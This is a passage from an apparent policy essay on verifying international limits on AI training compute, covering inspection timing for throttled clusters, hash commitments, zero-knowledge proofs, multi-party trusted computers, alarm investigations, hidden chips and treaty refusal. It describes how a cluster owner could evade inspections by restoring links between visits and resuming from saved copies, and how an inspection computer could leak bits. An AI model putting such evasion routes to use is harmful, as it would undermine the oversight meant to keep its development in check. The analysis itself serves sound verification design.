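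| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 145 days | 289 days |

With a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶, visits every 30 days would leave at least 115 days for a response, and visits every 90 days would leave at least 55, provided inspectors always noticed restored links. But an owner who knew the dates could slow the links again before each visit and afterward resume the run from a saved copy of the model. Visits should therefore come at unpredictable times.

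If the other parties want 60 days to respond, a visit has to fall within the first 85 days of the run. With six visits at random times in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 80 per cent, and with twelve it is about 96 per cent. An average of one visit a month, with instruments running between visits, therefore seems reasonable for this ceiling.

The restored cluster would reach a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours, too soon for any practical schedule of visits to work. Inspectors would have to rely on instruments that raise an alarm within minutes, or require that the chips stay off. Slow links would also be an inadequate conversion under this ceiling, because a single group of 128 chips could reach it in 226 days without any restoration.

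### Confirming a use without learning secrets

An AI model is a file that someone can copy, and the traffic in a data centre includes customers' private questions. A country would have good reason to keep a rival's inspectors away from both. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Inspectors who can't see the data need another way to check them. Russia accepted a measurement in place of seeing the covered Trident warheads, but it never got one for the covered launch tubes. A hash could serve this purpose by committing the owner to one version of the data, which the isolated computers could check later, without revealing the data to the inspectors.

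Inspectors for a warhead agreement could use similar equipment. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and tells inspectors only whether it passed. Both countries have to trust the electronics in such a system. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear states would accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Checking an AI model takes far more complicated electronics than checking a radiation reading.

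Cankaya's design therefore uses at least three separate computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless all the computers produce it. Glass splitters in the optical cables give the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The two sides would need to trust only simple parts like these, which they can examine under a microscope.

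Some risk of a leak would remain. The inspectors' computer could signal one bit of information by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerated. The inspectors' computer would also handle the model, for which even a few leaked bits could matter. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre that both sides have verified. A few shared sites would be easier to guard than a room in every data centre, but the owner would have to send its secrets outside its own building.

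Cryptography might eventually remove the need for such a room. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner proves mathematically, without revealing the declared model, that it produced a certain answer. One published method took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for a cluster of 200,000 chips. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

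### Who investigates an alarm

Suppose that in September the detectors raise alarms on 40 of the groups at once. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The alarm shows only that the chips did something the owner had not declared. The owner may have installed new software and forgotten to report it.

A failed check of the records could also have several causes. In Cankaya's design, an owner that can't produce the data behind a hash fails outright. If the data match the hash but the re-run gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work or the settings, or the equipment may be faulty. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage and ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but does not specify the steps.

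The parties would also have to decide who investigates. Two governments could inspect each other and take disputes to a joint commission like New START's BCC. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. In bilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. They recommend a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled partly on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would have three main powers:

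- to monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously;
- to inspect sites after an anomaly or a government's request, and to visit the most important ones routinely;
- to begin a challenge inspection automatically when its data show unusual computing.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments don't use their right to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. An automatic trigger for inspections is meant to deal with this problem by sparing governments from having to make an accusation.

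This is a sensible idea, but it would not have helped with the Trident tubes, where Russia was willing to make the accusation. An automatic inspection would provide more evidence but would not settle who judges it. The treaty would also have to specify how unusual the data must be to trigger one. If the threshold were too low, inspectors would waste time on false alarms, and if it were too high, the owner might be able to cheat without triggering an inspection.

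A treaty could at least require the owner to switch off the affected groups of chips until it had explained the alarm. In the example this would idle 5,120 chips, about 5 per cent of the cluster, and the owner could restart them once the matter was resolved. A navy could not make a comparable concession as easily. The rule would give the owner a reason to answer quickly, but the treaty would need to limit how often inspectors could invoke it and for how long, or a rival might raise doubts just to cause disruption.

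### Hidden chips, new software, cost and refusal

None of these tools would find chips that the owner never declared, which is the most serious technical objection to them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that owners unknown to researchers hold roughly a million AI chips. They point to a test in which software searching satellite images missed all four data centres below 10 megawatts. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a country took trouble to conceal it. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Monitoring declared clusters is therefore much more useful when the ceiling on operations is high.

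Software would also change during the year. Each new model or major update could change the cluster's power use, so inspectors would have to record permitted work again and the owner would have to declare more types of work. Kimpson tested one small model and doesn't know how the burden grows with the number of declared uses. If better training methods halved the computation needed for a dangerous model, the restored cluster could train one in about 72 days while staying below the legal limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months and think the inspection rules would need continuous revision.

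Nobody has established what the complete system would cost. Cankaya thinks it should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but this is a target rather than an estimate. Staffing could be a particular problem. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

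A great power could refuse to take part. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. New START scored 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. They attribute the high scores of the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties mainly to political symmetry, since each side had as much reason and ability as the other to demand strict inspections. They expect governments to accept reporting rules for advanced AI more readily than deep access to models and training data.

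The United States and China might develop a similar symmetry, but there was little sign of it in May 2025. When an interviewer asked U.S. Vice President J. D. Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes his answer.

A government could also join the agreement and later shut the inspectors out, as Russia did with New START in 2022. Shutting them out would warn the other parties, and the government would no longer need to hide anything. Under a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the other parties would then have about 145 days, plus the time needed to restore the links, to persuade the government to stop. If the ceiling were 10²⁴, the run could finish on the day the links were restored.
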